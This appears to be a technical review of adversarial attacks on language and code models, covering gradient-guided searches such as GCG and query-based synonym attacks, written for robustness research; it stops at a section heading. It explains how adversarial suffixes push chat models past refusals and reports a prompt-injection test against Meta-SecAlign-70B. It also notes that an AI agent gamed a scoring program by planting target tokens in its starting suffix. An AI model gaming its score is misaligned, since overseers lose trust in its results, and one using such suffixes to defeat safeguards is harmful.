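# Adversarial robustness algorithms for language and code models and their dependence on the model under test

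## What adversarial robustness means for language and code models

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately changes its inputs to cause errors. The change might be a replaced word or an added string of characters for a language model, or a renamed variable for a model that reads program code. Researchers measure robustness with attacks, which are algorithms that search through changed versions of an input for one that makes the model fail. Most attacks use a model's gradients or its answers to trial inputs to guide the search, so the failures they find depend on which model was used.

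People measure adversarial robustness for different reasons. Some systems face real opponents, such as spammers trying to get past a filter. Others have no opponent and fail only by chance, but random testing is unlikely to find rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. The paper also gives a scientific reason, which is that many edits that defeat a model don't fool people, and this difference is one measure of how far machine learning still is from human judgement.

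Two harmless failures illustrate the kind of error that attackers look for. The first comes from *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), in which Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues trained a small neural network to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. The network correctly labelled a review containing the words "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but labelled it positive when "discovered" replaced "found".

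The failure on code, reported in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2019), involves code2vec, a model that predicts a function's name from its body. Given a short Java function that sorts an array, code2vec predicted the name "sort" with a probability of 98.54%. Renaming one variable from `array` to `ttypes`, which doesn't affect what the program does, changed the prediction to "contains", with a probability of 99.97%. Both networks are tiny compared with current models, so they are useful for establishing definitions but are poor evidence about today's systems.

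### Tokens, loss and gradients

Both networks work on numbers rather than letters. Software splits the input into tokens, which are words, names or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called an embedding. In the film-review models, each embedding starts as a list of 300 numbers. The network then does arithmetic on the embeddings using its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

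The loss measures how wrong an output is as a single number. For a classifier it is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the right label. In the sorting example, the loss starts at −ln 0.9854, about 0.015. After the renaming, the model gives "contains" a probability of 99.97%, which leaves at most 0.03% for "sort", so the loss rises to at least 8.1.

The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each number that enters the calculation increases. In training, an engineer repeatedly computes the gradient with respect to the weights and adjusts them slightly to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone, computes the gradient with respect to the input, and changes the input to raise the loss on the right answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, as with "contains", and lowers the loss on that answer instead.

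### From images to text and code

The method comes from image classification, although NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces work on evading simple spam filters to 2004. The term "adversarial examples" is due to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. They succeeded on every image they tried, with changes that are hard to see. On one small digit-reading network, random noise of strength 0.1 caused no errors, while changes found by search, with an average strength of only 0.058, caused an error on every image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step, x + ε·sign(∇ₓL), which moves every pixel by the same tiny amount ε in whichever direction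 raises the loss L. They explained that this works because the small changes add up. If a unit in the network has n input weights of average size m, the step shifts its output by εmn, and n can be very large even when ε is too small to notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then combined the goals of attacker and trainer in one formula, min over θ of E[max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)]. The attacker picks, from a set S of permitted changes, the δ that raises the loss most, and the trainer picks weights θ that keep even that loss low, which is the idea behind adversarial training. To find δ, they used projected gradient descent, which takes a series of small gradient steps and returns to S after each.

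This recipe does not carry over directly to text, because a word cannot be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. Adding a small step to the embedding of "found" produces a list of numbers that belongs to no word. An attacker can round it to the nearest real word, but Yefet and colleagues note that following the gradient is then no longer guaranteed to be the best move. The attacker also cannot spread the change thinly over thousands of inputs, which the sum εmn relies on, because a review has a few hundred words and every edit replaces a whole one. Text attacks that have gradients therefore use them mostly to suggest which replacements to try. Greedy coordinate gradient, a widely used attack on chat models, works this way.

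Meaning is also harder to preserve in text and code than in images. An image changed by a small enough ε looks the same to any viewer, so limiting that one number is enough to preserve its meaning. No such number exists for text, where every edit is visible and a single "not" can reverse a sentence. The requirements for code are stricter still, because the changed program must compile and do what it did before.

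### The allowed set

Before an attack starts, the tester has to say which changes count. The allowed set S(x) holds every version x′ of an input x that the rules of the test permit, including x itself. For word substitution, the usual recipe gives each position i a short list Wᵢ of permitted words, with the original word on it, and lets the attacker choose from all the lists at once:

S(x) = { x′ : x′ᵢ ∈ Wᵢ for every position i }

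Jia and colleagues used this definition in 2019, and *S-GBT* (2026), a method for proving that a classifier withstands synonym swaps, uses the same one.

Most of the judgement goes into choosing which substitutes to list for each word. Jia and colleagues took each word's eight nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors built to keep antonyms apart, dropped any that were too far away, and at test time used a language model to exclude swaps that made the text implausible. They also fixed the lists based on the original sentence. An earlier attack had recomputed them after each edit, so one swap could allow or rule out others, and a word could change several times and end up far from the original. They also considered having the model treat all neighbouring words as one word, which would remove the problem, but linking neighbours of neighbours puts 19,122 words of a 50,000-word vocabulary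 into a single group that contains "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

Researchers disagree about how well such swaps preserve meaning. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that replaces influential words with near-synonyms. People's labels for the original and altered text agreed for 92% of film-review sentences and for 85% of sentence pairs in a task about whether one statement follows from another. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had people judge the individual word swaps made by four attacks on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks did not preserve meaning.

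The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different tests. A review can contain a clumsy synonym and still be plainly negative, so agreement on the label is a more lenient test than judging each swap. For a robustness score the label matters most, since a model that mislabels an awkward but clearly negative review has still made a mistake. Even on the lenient test, though, some of the counted failures may be correct answers because the swap changed the true label. Jin and colleagues give an example in which a statement no longer follows from its premise after "a kid is running" is changed to "a girl is running".

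Code offers a firmer criterion, because one can ask whether the program behaves as before. Yefet and colleagues used only two changes that are safe without any analysis of the program: renaming a variable and adding a line that does nothing. Declaring an unused variable called `upperhexdigits` at the end of the sorting function was enough to make code2vec predict "escape" with a probability of 100%. But the correct answer can change even when the program's behaviour does not. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a study of models that write comments for code, describes a function `avg_velocity` that divides distance by time. If the function is renamed `density` and its arguments `mass` and `volume`, the computer performs the same division, but the function needs a different comment. The researchers would not count a changed comment there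 as a failure. They do count a case in which they renamed `remove` to `delete` and `index` to `index1` in another function, and the model described a method that removes a named member from an object as one that "deletes a refresh from the specified name (does not exist)". The allowed set thus depends on the task as well as on the input.

With chat models, the attacker often must leave the request unchanged and can only append an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that need not mean anything. S(x) is then the set of inputs made up of the request followed by any string of a given length. Because a chat model writes free text instead of choosing a label, the test also needs a judge, which can be a rule, a person or another model, to decide whether an output counts as a failure.

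### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test items on which the model is right for every input in the allowed set. For a model f and N test items, each an input xⱼ with a right answer yⱼ:

robust accuracy = (1/N) × (number of items j for which f(x′) = yⱼ for every x′ in S(xⱼ))

A model gets no credit for an item x if it answers any input in the allowed set S(x) incorrectly. Since S(x) includes x itself, robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy. The formula does not involve any attack, and as long as the tester fixes S(x) without reference to the model f, it applies the same rule to the same inputs for every model. Comparing two models would be easy if testers could compute robust accuracy.

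Testers cannot check every permitted version of an input unless the set is very small. A 20-word sentence in which each word can be kept or replaced with one of ten synonyms has 11²⁰ versions, about 6.7 × 10²⁰. Trying a million of them a second would take about 21 million years. Jia and colleagues put the median IMDB review at 10³¹ permitted versions and the largest at 10²⁷¹. A 20-token suffix drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 can take about 10⁹⁰ forms. Testers therefore search only part of the set and report what they find.

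### Access, budget and success rate

Attacks differ in how much access they have to the model. A white-box attack uses the model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attack uses only its outputs, which may include probabilities or just the final label. NIST defines white-box access more broadly, to include knowledge of the training data, and calls intermediate levels of access gray-box.

Attacks also differ in which model the attacker searches on. In a direct attack, this is the model under test. In a transfer attack, the attacker searches on a different model, called the source model, and then feeds the failing inputs to the model under test. The search therefore requires no access to the model under test. Transfer attacks work often enough to matter, and Szegedy and colleagues noticed in 2013 that changes found on one network caused errors in others.

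Every attack has a budget, which limits the number of model queries, search steps or arithmetic operations it can use. The attack success rate is the share of test items for which the attack finds a failure within that budget, under a stated definition of failure. When Jin and colleagues ran their TextFooler attack against BERT on IMDB reviews, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6%. The attack used an average of 1,134 queries per review and changed 6.1% of the words. It therefore succeeded on 77.3% of all the reviews, or 85% of those BERT had originally classified correctly. Either figure could be called the success rate, and Carlini and colleagues observe that papers differ on whether the model has to get the original input right.

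### What a search can prove

A failing input is conclusive. Anyone can run the model on it and see the wrong answer, and that item no longer counts towards robust accuracy, however the attacker came by the input. A search that finds nothing proves nothing by itself. Jia and colleagues' attack, a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of altered reviews and recombines the most damaging, worked with 60 candidates at a time for 40 rounds. Against 10³¹ possibilities that is next to no coverage. The items that survive an attack are the ones on which the model really is robust plus the ones whose failures the search missed, which gives

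robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

An attack gives only an upper bound on a model's robustness. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because establishing it requires showing that no attack works, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

The bound can be very loose. Jin and colleagues reran TextFooler on BERT without the step that finds which words most influence BERT's output. The weakened attack picked words at random instead, and changed the same share of them as before. On short film reviews, BERT's accuracy was 68.3% under the weakened attack and 11.5% under the full one, so a tester who had only the weaker version would have measured nearly six times the accuracy.

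A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof that covers all of S(x) at once. Jia and colleagues computed such proofs, and the share of items that have one is the certified accuracy. They reported both bounds on 1,000 IMDB reviews for two standard designs of the time, a convolutional network (CNN) and a recurrent one (LSTM).

| Network and training | Accuracy under attack (upper bound) | Certified accuracy (lower bound) |
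|---|---|---|
| CNN, ordinary training | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| CNN, with randomly altered examples added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| LSTM, trained to be provably robust | 64.7% | 63.0% |
| CNN, trained to be provably robust | 75.0% | 74.2% |

On these reviews the provably robust CNN is better than the LSTM, because its lower bound of 74.2% is above the LSTM's upper bound of 64.7%. The order of the two CNNs at the top is unproven because their intervals overlap, even though one leads by 27 points under attack. The altered examples may have made that network more robust, or they may have made its failures harder for this particular algorithm to find. Jia and colleagues allow that a stronger attack could lower its accuracy below 35.2%. Most published comparisons have only the kind of figure shown in the middle column. How far such a figure exceeds a model's true robust accuracy depends on how well the search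 suited that model, and Carlini and colleagues warn that the best attack on one model might do much worse on another.

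## Gradient-guided search on text models

Gradients help a text attack choose among replacements without trying every one. With 20 positions open to change and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 640,000 single replacements, and finding the exact loss for each takes a separate run of the model. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) estimates all the losses from one forward pass, which computes the output and its loss, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient.

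### Estimating the effect of a swap

Suppose that token a stands at some position and the attacker considers replacing it with token b. Write e(a) and e(b) for their embeddings, and g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. Close to e(a), the loss changes at a nearly constant rate in each direction, so a small step h changes it by about h · g, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Replacing a with b is a step of e(b) − e(a), which gives

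change in loss ≈ (e(b) − e(a)) · g

The same g serves for every candidate b, so one backward pass is enough to score the whole vocabulary.

Most papers write this with one-hot vectors, which have a 1 for the token that is present and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. *ADAPT* (2026), a paper on finding prompts that reveal what a model's internal features respond to, explains that looking up an embedding in a table has no gradient, but multiplying a one-hot vector by the table gives the same result and does have one. The gradient's entry for token b is e(b) · g, and the estimate for the swap is the entry for b minus the entry for a.

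A made-up example with two-number embeddings shows how the ranking of replacement tokens depends on the gradient g. Let e(a) = (1, 0), e(b) = (0, 1) and e(c) = (2, 0.5). On a first model, g = (−0.5, 2), so replacing a with b scores (−1)(−0.5) + (1)(2) = 2.5, and replacing a with c scores (1)(−0.5) + (0.5)(2) = 0.5. A second model has the same embeddings but g = (1, −0.5), so b scores −1.5 and c scores 0.75, which reverses the ranking.

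| Replacement for a | Step | Estimate on the first model | Estimate on the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | (−1, 1) | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| c | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.75 |

An attacker trying to raise the loss would choose b on the first model and c on the second. On the second model, b should lower the loss and make the right answer more probable. Real models differ more than these two, because each has its own embeddings and often its own vocabulary.

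Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that reads news articles character by character and sorts them into four topics. The classifier labeled an article about the hundredth birthday of Soweto, a township in South Africa, as "World" with 57% confidence. Changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the label to "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence. To combine several edits, they used a beam search, which keeps the ten most promising altered texts and computes a new gradient for each before the next edit. When the attack could change up to 10% of the characters, it made the classifier choose a wrong label with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of articles.

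Whole words were much harder to attack. The researchers required each replacement to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and they did not replace common function words. Under these rules, they found one or two swaps that changed the classifier's label for only 41 film-review sentences, 2% of those it had labelled correctly. In one, "terrific" replaced "good" in a remark that "enigma" was a good name for a baffling film. The small set of allowed replacements probably explains much of the difference, since the same gradient method worked well on characters.

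### One trigger for many inputs

HotFlip looks for a separate change to each input. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used the same estimate to find a trigger, a short sequence of words that causes errors when placed in front of almost any input. They started with a neutral trigger such as "the the the", attached it to a batch of reviews, and averaged the gradient over the batch to find tokens that would lower the loss on a chosen wrong label. Working from left to right, they tried the best few candidates at each position and kept the combinations with the lowest actual loss on the batch.

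Adding one word found this way to positive reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 46%. Three words cut it to 29.1%, and ten cut it to 13%. The search excluded words that express sentiment, so it could not succeed simply by adding negative words.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, brought this kind of search to chat models with greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. The attack searches for an adversarial suffix that makes the model begin its reply with a desired output. Researchers mostly use GCG on requests that a model has been trained to refuse, but the procedure is the same for a harmless one. If the request is for a lemon cake recipe, the desired output might be "Sure, here is a recipe for lemon cake". The loss is

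L = −ln p(desired output | request and suffix)

The probability p is the product of the probabilities the model gives each token of the desired output, given the tokens before it. If each of ten tokens has a probability of one half, the loss is 10 × ln 2, about 6.9. Zou and colleagues targeted only the opening of a reply because a model that starts by agreeing tends to go on to comply. They included the request's wording in that opening because a suffix could otherwise make the model say "Sure" by changing the subject.

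In their standard set-up the suffix has 20 tokens, and one step goes as follows (the figures assume a vocabulary of 32,000):

1. The attack runs the model forward and backward once, which yields a gradient entry for every vocabulary token at every suffix position, 640,000 entries in all.
2. At each position it shortlists the 256 tokens with the lowest entries, which are the ones that should reduce the loss most. This leaves 5,120 possible replacements.
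3. It draws 512 replacements at random, each time picking a position and then a token from that position's shortlist.
4. It runs the model forward on each of the 512 altered suffixes and computes the real loss.
5. It keeps the altered suffix with the lowest loss and begins the next step from there.

Each step of Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) changes one position, or coordinate, in the suffix and greedily takes the candidate with the lowest loss. The attack compares the 512 candidates with each other but not with the current suffix, so the loss can rise between steps and the search can return to suffixes it has already tried. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that about 6% of the suffixes GCG evaluated were repeats.

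The fourth step accounts for nearly all of the computation, with 256,000 evaluations over 500 iterations. It is necessary because the gradient estimate is only reliable for small changes, and replacing a token is usually a large one. Li and colleagues compared the gradient's ranking of shortlisted tokens with their ranking by real change in loss. The agreement between the two rankings was 0.044, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Penalising tokens whose embeddings lie far from the current one raised it to 0.285. The gradient is therefore almost no help in choosing among shortlisted tokens. The shortlist itself may still be much better than a random draw from the vocabulary, because these figures cover only tokens already on it.

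Using the real loss also lets the search tolerate a poor gradient. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) describes a version of GCG that replaces the computed gradient with a predicted one and leaves the rest unchanged. The prediction need not be exact because it is only used to produce a reasonable shortlist.

Small changes to the search can greatly change the measured result. AutoPrompt, a 2020 method, works like GCG but picks one position before each step and tries replacements only there. Zou and colleagues tested how often each method could make a model produce an exact string, using 100 strings and 512 candidates per step. On Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, AutoPrompt succeeded on 25% of the strings and GCG on 88%. On Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 3% and 57%.

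A change that helps on one model can also hurt on another. Li and colleagues compared GCG with I-GCG, a variant that adds a better starting suffix and extra guidance for the search, using the same number of steps and candidates for both. On Llama-2-7B, I-GCG scored 89.6% and GCG 58.2%. On the four newer models in the test, I-GCG did worse than GCG, with the widest gap on Qwen3.5-4B, where it scored 58.2% against GCG's 77.9%. (These scores average the grades that two judge models gave each reply, so they are not strictly the share of successful attacks.)

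### Searching between tokens

An attacker can also optimize a mixture of tokens at each position before choosing one. The search feeds the model a weighted average of the embeddings of all tokens in the vocabulary. The weights are continuous, so gradient descent can adjust them in small steps, as it does with pixel values. Researchers call this a continuous relaxation.

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) describes GBDA, an attack that uses mixtures of tokens. GBDA keeps a score for every token at every position, adds random noise to the scores, and converts them into shares that sum to 1 at each position. The noise makes each trial mixture lean towards particular tokens, much as a random draw would, and a temperature setting controls how strongly. The attack adjusts the scores to make the classifier fail, while extra terms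 in the loss penalise clumsy language and changes of meaning. It then draws up to 100 texts from the resulting probabilities and stops at the first one the classifier gets wrong. The attack cut BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5% on news topics and from 93.0% to 3.0% on IMDB reviews.

As with TextFooler's swaps, some of the counted failures may be correct answers, because GBDA discourages changes of meaning but does not prevent them. In one published example of a successful attack, on a task of judging whether one statement follows from another, GBDA replaces "no" with "varying" in a sentence about whether pesticide in water has an assigned limit.

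GBDA draws many texts because rounding a low-loss mixture to real tokens can raise the loss. If tokens b and c from the earlier example have shares of 0.6 and 0.4, the model receives 0.6 × (0, 1) + 0.4 × (2, 0.5) = (0.8, 0.8), which is not the embedding of any token. Rounding to the token with the larger share gives b, at (0, 1). Even if gradient descent has brought the loss close to zero at (0.8, 0.8), the loss at (0, 1) may still be high. In a 20-token suffix, the attack has to round 20 such mixtures at once, and rounding each one changes the context for the others.

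Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, dealt with rounding during the search. After each gradient step, a first projection adjusts the shares so that none is negative and they sum to 1. If a step leaves three tokens with shares of 0.9, 0.5 and −0.1, the projection subtracts 0.2 from each and sets negative results to zero, giving 0.7, 0.3 and 0. This projection tends to remove weak candidates. A second projection limits how evenly the remaining shares are spread by capping 1 − Σp², where p runs over the shares. This quantity is 0.42 for shares of 0.7 and 0.3, and 0 for a single token. Lowering the cap pushes each position towards one token.

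At every step, the attack also rounds the mixture to text, computes that text's real loss, and keeps the best text found so far. On one example prompt, the projections narrowed about 65,000 possible tokens per position to around ten. Even then, the search could take many steps to find a better rounded suffix.

After 60 seconds per prompt on a version of Vicuna-7B, projected gradient descent succeeded on 87% of prompts, GCG on 83% and GBDA on 40%. The small lead over GCG is weak evidence that relaxation works better, because Geisler and colleagues ran 25 of their own attacks in parallel and divided the time between them, and had tuned their method's settings on the same model with half of the prompts. Zou and colleagues recorded a success rate of only 4% for GBDA on a Vicuna-7B model, which suggests that the settings matter a lot, though the two tests may have differed in other ways.

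### From tokens to text and back

All these searches work on lists of tokens, but someone using a hosted chat model can usually send only text. The tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, may then split that text differently from the way the attack did. Guo and colleagues give the example of an attack that puts the tokens "jui" and "cy" next to each other. The tokeniser splits the resulting text, "juicy", into "juic" and "y", so the model receives different tokens from those the attack optimised.

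In GBDA's tests, splitting the text into tokens again changed only about 2% of tokens, and Guo and colleagues measured all their accuracies after this step. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same precaution for projected gradient descent, which converts each rounded suffix to text and back. Many implementations of GCG instead convert the suffix by itself and discard it if its tokens change. That check misses tokens that merge across the boundary between the suffix and the surrounding text. If a request ends in "note" and the suffix begins with "book", a tokeniser might produce the single token "notebook", even though each part is stable alone.

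*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing chat models, checks whether the token sequence for the whole conversation could arise from any text. Across 3,000 GCG runs, this check caught 2% more impossible sequences than existing checks, and the problem affected 94% of the runs. In some cases, up to 15% of the candidates that had passed the older checks were impossible. Correcting this, along with misplaced spaces and end-of-turn markers, raised the attack success rate by up to 28% on some models, with the same weights, prompts and attack algorithm. Poor token handling can therefore make a model look more robust than it is, and can also produce successes that nobody could reproduce by typing.

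### What the search takes from one model

A failing input carries traces of several parts of the model on which the attacker found it. The table lists what each attack uses.

| Attack | What the model's weights supply | Source of replacements | Chat template | Desired output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | Gradient at each character or word | The model's alphabet or word list | None | Any wrong label |
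| Universal triggers | Gradient averaged over many inputs | The model's vocabulary | None | A chosen label, answer or type of text |
| GBDA | Gradient for the shares in a mixture | The model's vocabulary | None | Any wrong label |
| GCG | Gradient at each suffix token, and the real loss | The model's vocabulary | The model's own | A fixed opening of the reply |
| Projected gradient descent | Gradient for the shares in a mixture, and the real loss | The model's vocabulary | The model's own | A fixed opening of the reply |

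Differences in vocabulary and tokeniser limit how far an attacker can combine models. Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes that would work on several models by adding up the models' gradients, which is straightforward only if the models share a tokeniser. Otherwise, the thousandth entry in each gradient refers to a different token. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024) describes an attack that uses two models with different tokenisers and retokenises the text for each. If an attacker reuses a suffix on a second model, that model's tokeniser may split it in different places and into a different number of tokens.

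The chat template is the fixed text and markers that software puts around a user's message. The suffix sits just before the marker that opens the model's reply, so a different template changes the context that the attack optimized the suffix for. *AdversariaLLM* reports that some public copies of models come with templates that differ from their developers' own. Some templates also insert the current date, so the same test run a week later uses a slightly different input.

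The choice of target output matters because models differ in how they begin a reply. An opening that one model often uses may be very unlikely from another, even if both would answer the request. The search then starts at a lower loss on the first model, for reasons that have little to do with robustness.

### Attack algorithms written by AI agents

An attack algorithm also involves design choices, such as how many candidates to try and when to restart. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents made these choices. The main agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had 33 published attack methods, their results and a program for scoring new ones. In each round it read the earlier results, wrote and ran a new attack algorithm, and used the score to plan the next one.

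The researchers chose a task that isolates the search, because tricks for getting round refusals don't help with it. They drew ten random tokens from a model's vocabulary as the desired output, and the attack had to find a 15-token suffix that would make the model produce them, with no request or other text in front. Each attack had a budget of 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, enough for roughly 290,000 forward passes through a model with 7 billion parameters. The agent developed its algorithms on Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. The final test used new random outputs and added two models not used in development, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B.

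The table gives the average loss for some of the methods, and a lower loss is better for the attacker. ADC is an older relaxation that gradually forces mixtures towards single tokens. "Tuned" means an automatic search tried 100 combinations of settings on Qwen-2.5-7B.

| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B (held out) | Llama-3-8B (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 |
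| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 2.72 |
| Projected gradient descent | 7.12 | 3.54 | 6.04 | 1.88 | 3.64 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 |
| ADC, tuned | 5.24 | 10.89 | 7.02 | 1.27 | 5.74 |
| Agent's version 53 | 0.72 | 4.17 | 3.30 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Agent's version 82 | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 |

The agent's two best algorithms averaged 1.85 over the five models, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned older method. The improvement extended to Llama-3-8B, which the agent had never used. But on Llama-2-7B both algorithms did slightly worse than plain GCG, although the agent had spent 44 of its 100 experiments on that model. The older ADC also beat them on Gemma-2-2B.

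The ranking of the models by how hard they are to control also depends on the attack. Qwen-2.5-7B is the hardest of the five to control with GCG and the easiest with version 82. Tuning can have a similar effect. The settings chosen for ADC on Qwen-2.5-7B reduced ADC's loss on that model but increased it on the other four.

Li and colleagues' improved version of GCG gives another reason to be cautious about rankings of attacks. It beat GCG on all five models in their own tests, but did worse than GCG on all five models tested in *Claudini*. The two papers used different tasks and mostly different models, and they may not have used the same version of the code.

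The agents mostly combined and adjusted existing ideas. Version 82 merges two forms of ADC with a gradient-rescaling method from another paper. When the researchers gave the agent only GCG and internet access, its best loss on the development outputs for Qwen-2.5-7B was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full collection. Some agents also found ways to score well without improving the search. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 noticed that the suffix was longer than the desired output, so it could put the desired tokens into the starting suffix. The researchers left that version out of the main comparison.

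They then ran version 82 on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in the documents it reads. The attack had to make the model answer with the single word "Hacked" instead of carrying out the user's harmless request. It succeeded in all 50 cases, while the best of the tuned older methods succeeded in 82%. The agent had developed version 82 on other models and for a different task.

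This shows that the algorithm works on many models, not that any single input does. For each case, version 82 computed new gradients on Meta-SecAlign-70B and searched for a new suffix, so these were all direct attacks. The 100% figure doesn't measure how often one of those suffixes would work on a second model. It may not hold for typed text either, because the researchers passed the tokens straight to the model without checking that they would survive conversion to text and back.

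## Query-guided search on text models

A black-box attack has no access to gradients, so it has to rely on the model's outputs for its queries. The number of queries it needs depends largely on whether the model returns probabilities, only a label, or free text.

The best-known attacks that rely on class probabilities date from 2018 to 2020, when BERT was a leading model. Their success rates are out of date, but researchers still use their search methods. For example, *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) describes a genetic algorithm of the kind first tried on text in 2018, and attacks on code use similar searches over variable names.

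### TextFooler step by step

TextFooler, the synonym attack, deletes words to learn what a gradient would otherwise show. Jin and colleagues set out the procedure as follows:

1. The attack queries the model with the original text and records the probability of the right label.
2. It deletes each word in turn and queries the model again. The drop in that probability is the word's importance score. If the deletion changes the label, the attack adds the rise in the new label's probability.
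3. It sorts the words by importance and removes function words such as "the" from the list.
4. For the most important word left, it collects up to 50 synonyms and keeps those with the same part of speech.
5. It inserts each synonym into the text, and a separate sentence-encoding model filters out versions whose meaning has moved too far. The attack queries the model under test on the rest.
6. If any version changes the label, the attack returns the one closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the synonym that lowers the right label's probability most, and goes on to the next word.

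Take the made-up review "The film has a warm heart and a clever ending", which a classifier labels positive with a probability of 0.96.

| Stage | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 1 | Positive, 0.96 |
| Delete each of the ten words | 10 | "clever" scores 0.25, "warm" 0.16, "heart" 0.06, the rest less |
| Try seven synonyms for "clever" | 7 | The best lowers the probability to 0.64 |
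| Try six synonyms for "warm" | 6 | One lowers it to 0.43, and the label changes |
| Total | 24 | |

Five of the ten deletions remove function words, which the attack never replaces. The total number of queries also depends on when the attack filters synonyms by meaning, which Jin and colleagues describe in two ways. In their pseudocode, the attack queries the model only on synonyms that pass the meaning filter, as in the table, but in their prose the model scores every synonym first. The second version would need 32 queries if 12 synonyms for "clever" and nine for "warm" had the right part of speech.

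If a second classifier relied mostly on "heart", the attack would start with that word. If one of five synonyms then changed the label, the attack would stop after 16 queries with a different altered sentence. The model under test thus determines which words the attack changes and when it stops. On IMDB reviews, Jin and colleagues' attack needed an average of 524 queries against a convolutional network, 666 against an LSTM and 1,134 against BERT. Because the attack stops at the first change of label, the model that guided the search may only barely misclassify the altered text, as with the 0.43 in the example.

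### Genetic search

TextFooler never goes back to a word it has replaced, so an early choice can rule out a better combination. The attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by working on 60 altered texts at once. To make each one, it picks a word at random, finds up to eight near-synonyms, and uses a language model to keep the four that best fit the context. It then queries the classifier and inserts the word that most raises the probability of the wrong label.

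In each later generation, the attack draws pairs of parent texts, favouring those closest to success. A child takes each word at random from one of its parents, and then has one more word replaced. The search ends when the model mislabels a text or after 20 generations. Each new text takes up to four queries, and a full run uses about 5,000 queries.

The attack could change at most 20% of the words in a review, and it succeeded on 97% of the IMDB reviews that an LSTM had classified correctly. Applying the same replacement step greedily, without a population, succeeded on 52%. On sentence pairs, where the attack could edit only a statement of about nine words, it succeeded on 70%.

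### Candidates from a second model

Both of these attacks take their synonyms from fixed word vectors, which ignore the surrounding sentence. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) instead gets replacements from a second model, BERT, which was trained to fill in hidden words and can therefore list words that fit at each position in a sentence. One run of BERT supplies candidates for the whole text. The attack ranks words much as TextFooler does, but masks each word instead of deleting it.

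Against a BERT classifier on IMDB, BERT-Attack cut accuracy to 11.4% with 454 queries per review, compared with 13.6% and 1,134 queries for TextFooler. BERT-Attack probably needs fewer queries partly because it stops at the first candidate that changes the label, while TextFooler tries all the candidates for a word and then picks the closest in meaning.

A replacement word can fit the context but change the meaning, since "good" and "bad" often fit equally well. Li and colleagues removed listed antonyms in sentiment tasks, but some changes of meaning remained. People labelled the original sentence pairs with 90% accuracy and the altered versions with 70%. In one published example of a successful attack, "Some rooms have balconies" becomes "Many rooms have balconies", and the classifier no longer labels the sentence as contradicting the claim that all rooms have balconies. Strictly speaking,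 neither sentence contradicts that claim, so the classifier's new answer is arguably better than its original one.

The helper could also make the attack more effective against BERT classifiers, because they started from the same pretrained weights as the helper. The attack also worked on unrelated models, reducing an LSTM's accuracy on IMDB to 10.2%. But on sentence pairs, it had to change 21.7% of the words to defeat ESIM, an older model not based on BERT, and only 7.4% to defeat a larger BERT. Li and colleagues suggest that ESIM is more robust because it encodes the two sentences separately. Another possible explanation is that BERT's suggestions work better against BERT models. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the helper was always BERT.

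### The same searches on the same word lists

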